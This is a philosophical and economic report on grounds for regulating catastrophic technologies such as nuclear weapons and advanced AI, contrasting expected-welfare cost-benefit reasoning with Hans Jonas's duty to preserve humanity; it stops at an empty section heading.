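# Grounds for regulating catastrophic technologies: a duty to preserve humanity or expected welfare

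## The question and the terms it needs

A catastrophic technology is one whose use, misuse or failure could kill much or all of humanity. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear case, and writers usually name synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence as newer ones. This report is about what can justify binding rules on such technologies, especially a rule that stops a company or state from building something that would probably do a great deal of good. One approach is to compare the probable gains and losses of welfare. The other is to treat preserving humanity as a duty, so that nobody may gamble with its survival.

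Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to license such a technology. The applicant expects it to cure diseases and make people much richer, but concedes a one in a thousand chance that it will end humanity. An economist advising the regulator multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and recommends a licence if the total is higher than the total for refusing. A lawyer, also advising the regulator, accepts these numbers but asks whether anyone is entitled to take that chance with everybody else's lives. The two may well agree about a particular application, but only the economist has a reason to reconsider if the applicant comes back with larger benefits.

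### Extinction and the catastrophes people survive

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war, Jonathan Schell imagined two disasters to separate the killing of people from the ending of humanity. In the first, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive on a habitable planet and may one day repopulate it. In the second, a substance sterilises everyone on Earth but leaves them otherwise unharmed, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early. Disasters are usually called terrible because they cut lives short, so anyone who finds the second one terrible needs another reason. A nuclear war that killed everyone would both cut lives short and end humanity, which makes it easy to miss that these are separate losses.

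In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) refined the idea of extinction in two ways. First, humanity will end at some point whatever anyone does, so the loss lies in ending early. Second, if *Homo sapiens* slowly gave way to descendants who could think and feel as well as we can, that need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. Greaves also describes disasters that people survive but that might be about as bad as extinction: a war or pandemic that permanently leaves a remnant living at subsistence level, or a permanent worldwide tyranny.

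Definitions of existential risk vary. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives the common academic definition, which covers both early extinction and the permanent, drastic destruction of humanity's potential. The U.S. Code's title on *Domestic Security* limits "existential risk" to human extinction and uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would seriously set back civilisation worldwide. In what follows, "extinction" means only the end of humanity.

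The distinction between extinction and other catastrophes matters more under a duty to preserve humanity than under expected welfare. Expected welfare puts every disaster on one scale, so a tyranny or a societal collapse counts according to the welfare lost. A duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist, taken literally, does not rule out a technology that would kill nine in ten people and leave the rest alive. Other duties would rule it out, but they need their own defence.

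### Expected welfare

Expected welfare is the sum of the welfare in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability. It applies the standard theory of choice under uncertainty to people's wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this theory expected utility and explains it.

Some invented figures show how it works. Put the welfare that everyone now alive can still look forward to at 10,000 units. If the technology works, it adds 100 units, a gain of one percent. If it fails, it wipes out all 10,000. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, granting the licence changes expected welfare by

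0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 99.9 − 10 = +89.9

Refusing the licence leaves expected welfare unchanged, so the economist recommends granting it. The economist would instead recommend refusal if the risk were above about one in a hundred, or above about one in fifty if the applicant could double the gain.

Those 10,000 units belong only to people now alive. Counting only them reflects a person-affecting view, on which outcomes are better or worse only through their effects on particular people, often just the living. On the impersonal view, the welfare of people who might never exist also counts. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, observes that individual deaths stand out on the person-affecting view, while existential risks become a central concern on the impersonal one. Suppose that including all the generations extinction would prevent raises the possible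 loss to 1,000,000 units. The sum is then 99.9 − 1,000, or about −900, so the economist says no.

Philosophers who take the impersonal view usually imagine a far larger future than that. Riedener, in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, works out what standard utilitarianism implies: raising the probability of survival by a millionth of a percentage point is worth about as much as saving a billion lives. (Riedener's own argument starts from a different ethic.)

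Maximizing expected welfare can favor caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One will help but not fully cure it. Of the other two, one is a perfect cure and the other is lethal, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. The theory recommends the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best, because choosing either of the others would risk killing the patient.

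The lawyer objects that this kind of caution depends on the figures. In the impersonal sum above, only the living enjoyed the one percent gain. If every later generation enjoys it too, the gain is worth 10,000 units and the total rises to +8,990. The economist then recommends the gamble again, although it puts the whole future at risk.

### What a duty adds

The kind of duty the lawyer has in mind belongs to deontology, the family of moral theories on which some choices are wrong however good their effects. In the stock example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient and transplanting the organs. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, even though four more people would live. A duty can likewise forbid a licence whose expected result is good, so the lawyer can accept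 that the total is +89.9 and still deny that a positive total makes granting the licence permissible.

Some arguments phrased in terms of duty rest on expected value. Schell wrote that "we have no right to gamble" with extinction, but his reason was that the stake is in effect infinite, and a fraction of infinity is still infinite. Expected value cannot rank the options if refusing the technology also carries some chance of extinction, because the expected loss is then infinite either way.

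An existential duty is a duty concerning humanity's continued existence that is held not to depend on the sum of welfare. One form, the duty not to endanger, forbids an agent from creating a risk of extinction. The other, the duty to preserve, requires an agent to reduce the total risk of extinction, whatever its source. The two forms reflect the distinction between causing a harm and failing to prevent it. For example, someone who holds a baby's head under water kills the baby, while someone who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle fails to save it.

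The duty to preserve humanity and the duty not to endanger it can conflict. If humanity faced a 1 percent chance of extinction from engineered plagues, and a new technology would cut that to 0.1 percent but add its own 0.1 percent chance of extinction, total risk would fall to about 0.2 percent. The duty to preserve would require building the technology, while the duty not to endanger would forbid it. The duty to preserve is structurally closer to the economist's method, since it requires everyone to minimise a quantity, though that quantity is extinction risk rather than welfare. The best-known statement of an existential duty is Hans Jonas's imperative that humankind must exist. As worded in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023), it does not specify which of the two duties applies.

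It also matters whether an existential duty is owed to anyone in particular. If I promise you something, I owe it to you. Jonker, in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, argues that this makes you the one to whom I should apologise and make redress if I break the promise, and the one with the power to forgive me. An existential duty might be owed to the living or the unborn, though if humanity ends the unborn will never exist to complain. The dead have also been proposed. The entry *Ethics of existential risk* draws on Edmund Burke's picture of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and those yet to be born, on which a generation that let humanity end might fail in a duty to all the generations before it. Or the duty may be owed to no one in particular, in which case it is harder to say who may complain of a breach.

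### What it takes for a rule to bind

In this report, a rule against endangering humanity is binding if it outranks competing interests, someone can enforce it, and those who would gain from breaking it cannot waive it.

A consideration has lexical priority, the strongest kind of priority, when no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh it. The name comes from the ordering of words in a dictionary, where the first letter decides and the second matters only in a tie. A regulator who gave lexical priority to avoiding extinction would consider benefits only when comparing options that carried exactly the same risk of extinction. Philosophers often call this fanatical, because it means giving up any amount of other goods for any reduction, however tiny, in the probability of a violation. A rule can outrank ordinary interests and still have a threshold above which it gives way. The Stanford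 Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a possible constraint against killing that gives way only when a thousand or more lives are at stake. An existential duty could have a threshold high enough to defeat profit or national advantage in every case a regulator is likely to see, but someone would have to defend the choice of threshold.

Law usually acts after harm has occurred, but after human extinction no one would be left to enforce it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI, and that this obligation includes an effective remedy when someone violates the right to life: holding those at fault accountable and giving victims redress. It concedes that the point may be moot if a superintelligent system ended humanity. To address extinction, enforcement has to target the risk itself, through a refused licence, a court order or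 a prosecution for endangerment. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes prosecution in *Endangering Humanity*, which argues for a new international crime of "postericide" covering conduct that could bring humanity close to extinction.

People who are owed a duty can enforce it, but they can usually waive it too. A duty owed to nobody can't be waived, but it leaves no obvious person to bring the case. Criminal law offers one way around this. Jonker told Knowledge at Wharton that we owe contract duties to the other party, whereas we owe the duties of criminal law, if we owe them to anyone, to the community. A prosecutor can therefore go ahead even when the victim has forgiven the offender. For catastrophic technologies, this only shifts the difficulty to the state, which speaks for the community but may be the party that most wants the technology.

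### Where the ground changes the decision

Suppose the regulator refuses the licence, and the applicant reapplies with the same machine and the same one-in-a-thousand risk but promises far greater benefits. If the regulator decides by expected welfare, it should grant the licence if the benefits are large enough. Under a duty not to endanger that has lexical priority, the added benefits make no difference, and the applicant would do better to spend the money on making the machine safer.

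The ground for regulation also affects who must prove what, and the American atomic bomb project offers a precedent. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues on the project whether a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Hans Bethe, who later headed the project's theoretical division, did the calculation and found it "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in John Horgan's interview *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, was more troubled, and two different rules are attributed to him. In a 1959 magazine feature quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped if calculation had proved the chance of disaster to be above roughly three in a million. In the version that ZNetwork takes from Toby Ord's book *The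 Precipice*, nobody was to make the bombs without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Read strictly, the 1959 rule allows the test unless someone proves that the risk exceeds the limit, while the other forbids making the bomb until someone proves it safe. Bethe later said that the magazine writer had misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance of ignition, in which case the choice of rule made no difference.

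It could have. Michael Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?* that the designers of an American thermonuclear bomb expected a blast of 6 megatons at the 1954 Castle Bravo test and got 15, and that the unexpected fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people. Nobody has a calculation like Bethe's for artificial superintelligence. The philosopher Torres reports Ord's estimate of about one in ten for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95 percent for annihilation. The economist needs a probability to calculate expected welfare. A lawyer who reads the duty not to endanger as putting the burden of proof on the builder can refuse the licence without one, because nobody has shown the technology to be safe.

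The advisers disagree most about consent. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient with severe heart disease may accept a high chance of dying in surgery, and we think that is the patient's decision. With a catastrophic technology, a few people impose the risk on everyone. Expected welfare does not require anyone's agreement, though people's fears and hopes count in the sum. If builders owe the duty to preserve humanity to each living person, each person can waive only their own claim, so one refusal would block the project. If they owe the duty to no one in particular, even the consent of everyone alive would not be enough to permit it.

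## The case for regulating by expected welfare

Governments already use a version of the economist's method. In a cost-benefit analysis, an agency adds up a proposed rule's costs and benefits in money and recommends the rule if the benefits are larger. US presidents since Reagan have required this for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules because agencies gave the result too little attention. To extend the method to catastrophic technologies, the economist needs a price for a small change in everyone's chance of dying.

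### Pricing a small risk of death

Economists infer the price from choices people already make. Suppose workers will take a job with an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death each year only if it pays $1,000 more a year. Ten thousand such workers receive an extra $10 million a year between them, and on average one of them dies from the added risk. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It reflects the pay people require to accept a small risk, not what they would accept in return for certain death.

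US agencies rely mainly on wage studies of this kind, while European agencies tend to ask people directly what they would pay. Economists can also look at what people spend on smoke alarms or bicycle helmets. The method in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) yields $14.2 million per statistical life for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

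Now suppose the US government could cut the chance of a disaster that would kill all 330 million Americans by 0.1 percentage points. At $10 million a life, the cut is worth

330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

In this calculation, the cut in risk counts as saving 330,000 lives, although in fact either everyone dies or nobody does. The economist can use the same method to put a dollar value on the applicant's one-in-a-thousand risk. Counting Americans alone, the machine's benefits must exceed $3.3 trillion for it to pass.

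### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risks over the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. Together these give at least a 17 percent chance of catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85 percent in a decade if the risk stays constant. On those figures, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

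They then propose a package that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes vaccines and protective equipment, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety. They assume that the package lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which means it would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand possible worlds that fit our present evidence.

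Shulman and Thornley define a catastrophe as killing at least five people in nine, so the cut in risk saves about 181,500 American lives on average. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting that benefit at 7 percent a year, the highest rate in US guidance, leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even if future generations are given no weight.

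Most of these assumptions are cautious. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic, its benefits are more than twenty times its costs, given a central estimate of the value of life and a 3 percent discount rate. The weak point is the size of the cut, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or a thirtieth of the decade's total. If the total were a tenth of their estimate, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even.

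The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on such guesses. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the world has seen about one pandemic that bad per century. Cutting the annual chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the projected cost of the measures.

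### Posner's earlier case

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, had tried something similar in *Catastrophe* (2004). He looked at asteroid strikes, climate change, bioterrorism and a particle collider accident that might convert the Earth into a small ball of "strange" matter. In *The Big One* (2007), a long review of the book, Parson sets out Posner's calculations and finds many of them shaky.

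Posner often worked backwards from what governments spend to avoid a disaster. Dividing the annual spending by the loss the disaster would cause gives the probability at which the spending would make sense. If the real probability is much higher, the government is probably spending too little. He valued the loss from extinction at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that number to include future people who would never live, and valuing each life at $50,000. The world was then spending about $4 million a year on the asteroid threat, which implied a yearly chance of extinction of roughly one in 100 million, close to the scientific estimate for a ten-kilometre asteroid. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, the spending implied a chance of about one in 800 million, but the estimate was one in 250,000.

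Posner valued a life at a few million dollars for most risks, but at only $50,000 for risks below one in a million a year. This has the odd result that the smaller asteroid costs $3 quadrillion in his figures, five times as much as the end of humanity. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the lower value persuasive. In standard theory, the price per unit of risk stays constant for small risks and changes only when they rise to around one in a thousand. Restoring the usual value would strengthen Posner's case for spending more on asteroids.

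Posner put the net benefit of a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State at $400 million. He multiplied a loss of $600 trillion by a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of disaster, which over ten years gave an expected loss of about $500 million, so the collider failed the test. But a team at the European laboratory CERN had put the upper limit on that chance at one in 500 million a year. With that figure, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider passes. Parson concludes that such calculations help frame the question but cannot settle it, because people who disagree about the collider disagree about how much risk to run for the sake of knowledge.

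Posner also had a welfare-based reason for caution that doesn't require exact probabilities. He argued that people in rich countries gain little happiness from becoming richer, so further wealth is unlikely to make up for added catastrophic risk. This argument is much weaker against an applicant who promises to cure cancer than against one who promises more consumer goods.

### The longtermist argument and its overshoot

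The benefits discussed so far go almost entirely to people alive today. Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be a chief concern in decisions made now, also counts benefits to everyone who might live later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because killing everyone would also prevent all later human history.

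*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012) gives the arithmetic behind claims like Riedener's about tiny changes in the chance of survival. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or 100 million lives. Estimates that include people settling other planets or minds running on computers give far larger figures. These figures outweigh everything else in the calculation, as do the unbounded expected losses that the economist Martin Weitzman derived for climate change.

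Bostrom proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It resembles the duty to preserve humanity in form, but Bostrom offers it as a rule of thumb for altruists and says it is not absolute, because people have other moral ends. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Some risk of extinction remains whatever we do, so following maximin would mean assuming that extinction is coming and enjoying ourselves.

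Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and he also argues from the size of the future for much greater efforts at prevention. Shulman and Thornley agree that governments should do more, but they object that this argument would justify extreme policies. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a tiny cut in risk is worth almost any sacrifice by the living. Governments would pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous research and build underground colonies whose residents never come out. They would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. Because voters would reject a government that did this, Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democracy cannot base its policy on the longtermist argument.

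They add that longtermists would lose little by accepting cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective measures already pass it and each further measure reduces risk by less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 percent chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of spread reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen destroys civilisation, the same laboratories reduce the total risk by only a quarter of a point. Longtermists can also persuade their fellow citizens to care about the future, and agencies can then count what people are willing to pay to protect it. If Americans were willing to pay $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors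 might rebuild.

This reply is convincing for public spending programmes but less so for licences. Shulman and Thornley themselves list very cautious regulation of new technology among the burdens a longtermist policy would impose, because people might miss out on cures and longer lives. A ban that removed a 0.1-percentage-point risk but cost Americans $5 trillion would fail the $3.3 trillion test above, but a longtermist would still want it. If a few lucrative technologies carry most of the risk, the two policies could differ greatly.

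### Why a dangerous century may be worth less to save

Longtermists tend to believe both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the first belief undermines the second. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* now, then has a chance 1 − *r* of gaining another *v* in the next century, and so on. The total is

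*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

At a risk of 20 percent per century, that is worth five centuries. At 0.1 percent it is worth a thousand.

Now suppose a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*, so the policy is worth

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

The value of cutting risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more danger to remove, but it shortens the future we save in the same proportion. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent per century is worth ten years, and so is cutting it from 2 to 1.8 percent. If the policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is high. A cut of 0.1 points is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only six months when it is 20 percent.

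More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth half as much as the present century. If every century has the same value, a policy that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would still be worth only five-ninths as much as the present one.

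The astronomer Carl Sagan's idea of a "time of perils" would restore the astronomical figures. On this view, humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to handle it, but if it survives the next few centuries, the risk will drop and stay low. Getting through this century then gives us a chance at a very long and safe future. The following are Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a policy that removes a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20 percent per century during the perils.

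| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The period of peril has to be short, and the risk after it extremely low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of death for a weekend with someone who faces it for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

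Defenders of the time of perils hypothesis give several reasons to expect the risk of extinction to fall. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and more united, but Thorstad replies that uniting the nations would increase a large country's reason to care about extinction at most twentyfold, far less than the argument needs. Others point to space settlements, which would protect us against asteroids. But Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 per century, and an engineered plague or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars. Thorstad finds Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument more convincing. It holds that as people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad objects, however, that the danger comes more from technology than from consumption, and that societies may not spend as wisely as Aschenbrenner's model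 assumes.

One defence is that advanced AI might end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad leaves this defence aside as too large for the paper, but it is the most important one for a regulator deciding whether to license such an AI.

A longtermist can also reply that we needn't be confident that we live in a time of perils. Someone who gives a one-in-ten chance to the most hopeful case in the table should still value the policy at 16 centuries or more. If the later risk were one in a million per century, the policy would be worth about 16,000 centuries in the hopeful case, and even a small chance of that case would account for most of the policy's expected value. The reply works, but it makes today's policy depend on a guess about how safe people will be thousands of years from now.

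None of this weakens the case based on the interests of people alive today. Thorstad grants that some measures may be worth taking for their sake, and says the models do little to challenge such measures.

### A risk-averse argument for extinction

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, raises a stranger difficulty. Anyone who adds up all future welfare has to allow that a long future could be miserable. Pettigrew considers four possibilities and assigns each a value, where one unit is a year of extremely happy human life:

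- a long happy future, worth 10¹⁹ units, with a probability of one in a million;
- a long mediocre future or a shorter happy one, worth 10¹³, which is by far the most likely;
- extinction within a century, worth 10⁶, with a probability of one in a thousand;
- a long miserable future, worth −10¹⁹, with a probability of one in a billion.

A donor can give to a fund that works for a long, happy future or to one that works for a quiet, painless end to humanity. The first fund makes extinction less likely. But some of its work will make the future long without making it happy, so it also raises the probability of the worst future, by a third as much as it raises the probability of the best. Ordinary expected welfare still favours the first fund.

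Pettigrew then replaces expected utility with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for risk aversion. A risk-averse person starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted at less than its probability. In Pettigrew's example, the risk aversion is mild, and a 50 percent chance of doing better counts as about 35 percent. A birdwatcher with this attitude would be as happy with a guaranteed 35 new species as with an even chance of 100 or none. But a one-in-a-million chance counts as only one in a billion. A slight rise in the chance of the happy future then matters about a thousandth as much as an equal rise in the chance of the miserable one, so on this theory the donor should pay for extinction.

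The argument extends to people who aren't risk-averse themselves. Pettigrew imagines a climber leading a roped party of eight, three of whom would rather turn back than risk serious injury. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because someone who chooses for others and may harm them should give extra weight to the cautious. Most people are somewhat risk-averse, so anyone choosing for humanity, as a regulator does, may have to choose as a risk-averse person would.

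One reply is that the happy future contains valuable things, such as art and science, that have no opposite in the miserable one. Another is that the existence of thinking beings is good in itself. Pettigrew doubts the second, because people who live in misery never do the things that make human existence valuable. A third reply is that Buchak's theory is wrong, because a risk-averse birdwatcher who faces two choices in a row can end up with 98 species when another pair of choices would have guaranteed 100. Pettigrew answers that a birdwatcher who knows both choices are coming will plan ahead and get the 100. Pettigrew finds no flaw in the argument but still hopes there is one.

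The conclusion depends heavily on the probabilities, though. If the long happy future had a better than 36 percent chance, and the other assumptions stayed roughly the same, the same cautious donor would give to the fund for survival. The argument also doesn't apply to cost-benefit analysis, which starts from what living people would pay to stay alive, because they would not pay for a quiet end. It does apply to longtermists, who rest their case on the total welfare of the future. For them, survival is valuable only if the future is likely enough to be good, and that condition will not satisfy a lawyer who wants a duty to preserve humanity.

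### The rules this ground supports

The expected-welfare ground applies best to public spending, which should go first where a dollar reduces risk the most. Posner's backwards method can mislead here because, as Parson points out, a terrible risk that nobody can reduce justifies no spending, while a cheap measure may remove another risk entirely. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) weighs the costs and benefits of protecting people from tsunamis. Warning sirens and better emergency services would probably cost less than the average yearly losses they prevent. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth.

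The same logic applies to a safety standard. If a life is valued at $10 million, each reduction of one in a million in the probability of killing all Americans is worth $3.3 billion, so the regulator should keep tightening the standard until the next such reduction would cost more than that. The economist can accept the remaining risk because removing it would cost people more than they would be willing to pay.

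Liability can give builders a reason to find the safety measures themselves. In a 1947 case the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone who causes an accident should pay if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after extinction no court would be left to award damages. A charge on the risk avoids both problems, because the state collects it beforehand. If an applicant made the machine a thousand times safer, the charge would fall from $3.3 trillion to $3.3 billion. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* favours a mix of liability, regulation and risk-based taxes that brings risks down to efficient levels. It warns that outright bans, on deepwater drilling for example, are often undesirable even where they would work.

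Expected welfare can still support a ban when regulators could learn more by waiting. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) compares such a ban to buying an option. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some loss now to keep the power to prevent it later.

In the earlier example, the living have 10,000 units of welfare at stake and gain 100 if the technology works. If the regulator thinks the machine is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 1.5 percent risk of extinction, licensing it today has an expected value of about +24. A two-year ban reduces the gain by 10 units, but testing during the ban will show which case is true. If the machine is safe, people gain 90, and if it isn't, the regulator refuses the licence and they lose nothing. The ban therefore has an expected value of 45, so the economist recommends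 it even though an immediate licence also has a positive expected value. The economist would lift the ban if the tests went well, or if the applicant could offer a large enough gain.

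## Hans Jonas's case for a duty that humanity continue to exist

The lawyer wants a reason to refuse the licence that no better offer could override. Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher who emigrated before the Second World War, tried to provide one. He began in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), but admitted at the end that he was stuck because he had a new imperative and no foundation for it. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984), he looked for that foundation in metaphysics rather than religion.

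### A longer reach

Jonas opens the 1973 essay with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. In it, people plough the earth, net fish and snare birds, but the earth never tires and the sea never empties. Jonas thinks that until recently people assumed nature would recover from whatever they did, and that if a city fell, another would rise.

Jonas argues that earlier ethics developed to fit actions whose foreseeable effects were close at hand. "Love thy neighbor" and Kant's rule against treating people merely as means both concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with one another. The good or harm of an act soon became clear, so anyone of good will could judge it without expert knowledge, and nobody blamed people for the distant effects of a well-meant act. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and through generations, accumulate,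 and often can't be undone. Our power to act has also outgrown our ability to predict the results. Jonas therefore makes it a duty to find out what our actions will do and to admit how much we don't know.

Jonas's history of ethics is slightly oversimplified. Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, points out that Kant called it a crime against human nature to stop later generations from deciding matters for themselves. The older moral rules also cover more than Jonas suggests, since someone who fires a missile at a city on another continent breaks the ordinary rule against killing. But they don't cover a version of Schell's sterilisation disaster in which everyone takes the sterilising substance willingly, because humanity would end without anyone wronging a neighbour.

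Jonas argues that Kant's categorical imperative also fails to establish a duty that humanity continue to exist. The imperative tells us to act only on rules that we could will everyone to follow. It forbids false promises, for example, because if everyone made them, nobody would believe a promise. But there is no contradiction in the idea of humanity ending, or of one generation securing its own happiness in a way that leaves no later generations.

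Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, a dissertation on Jonas, explains why this gap matters. If we owe later generations a decent world but have no duty to ensure that they exist, we wrong them if we leave them a ruined planet, but not if we ruin it so thoroughly that nobody is born. This result is awkward but not contradictory. A couple who would neglect a child also avoid wronging it by having none, and most people would think they had chosen well. So Jonas can't rest his case on the gap in earlier ethics and has to show that humanity ought to continue.

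### An imperative for governments

Jonas states the new imperative in several ways. He first says that we must act so that the effects of our actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". More simply, he says that we must not compromise the conditions for humanity's indefinite survival. He addresses the imperative to public policy, since one person's private choices seldom have effects on that scale. Unlike Kant, who asks each of us to imagine what would happen if everyone acted as we do, Jonas is concerned with what will actually happen when millions of people act together.

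Jonas's imperative doesn't depend on how well life goes. He writes that humanity ought to go on even if unhappiness persistently outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. Pettigrew's risk-averse donor, by contrast, would pay for a quiet end to humanity to avoid a slight chance of a long and miserable future. The drawback of Jonas's view is that it would oblige people to keep a wretched world going. His best defence, in a passage Chernilo quotes, is that what matters most is to "keep open the horizon of possibilities". As long as there are people, they may yet do better. This is a good answer to ordinary misery, but it doesn't work well for misery that nobody could ever change, unless Jonas denies that such a life is "genuine".

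The imperative also covers both forms of existential duty. The ban on compromising humanity's survival is a duty not to endanger, but Jonas also holds that there should always be a world fit for people and people living in it, which sounds like a duty to preserve. Tiarsmith observes that the claim that humanity ought to exist does not, by itself, distinguish between extinction caused by people and extinction caused by an asteroid. The distinction comes from Jonas's further claim that we are responsible only for what is in our power. By that reasoning, nobody is to blame for an asteroid that nobody could have stopped, but a government that could deflect one has a duty to do so.

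### The heuristics of fear

To apply the imperative when forecasts conflict, Jonas proposes a "heuristics of fear", a method of discovery through fear. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that Jonas thinks we recognise an evil sooner than a good, and find out what we value in human life by imagining its loss. We therefore have a duty to imagine the distant effects of our technology, and a second duty to let those effects frighten us. The second duty takes effort, whereas fear of a violent death comes naturally. Jonas therefore expected sane fear to prevent nuclear war in most cases, and worried more about slow disasters whose victims nobody alive will meet.

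A mere possibility is enough to teach us a principle, since a thought experiment can do so even if the events in it never happen. But Jonas then adds a rule for decisions. He gives the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss because the stakes are enormous and our predictions are poor.

Fear has a good record as a method of discovery. Teller imagined the worst when he asked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and his question led Bethe to do the calculation. Jonas's rule for decisions is harder to defend. If the mere possibility of disaster had been enough to stop the bomb project, calculating anything would have been pointless. Almost any technology could conceivably lead to the end of the world, but so could refusing one, since the rejected technology might have stopped a plague.

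Jonas needs a way to tell serious fears from idle ones, and his duty to investigate the effects of technology suggests one. A fear should prompt an inquiry, and if the inquiry can't rule out the worse forecast, that forecast should guide the decision. On this reading, Bethe's calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere would have allowed the Trinity test to go ahead. An applicant who concedes a one in a thousand chance of extinction would not get permission, because they haven't ruled extinction out.

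### Why nobody may stake humanity

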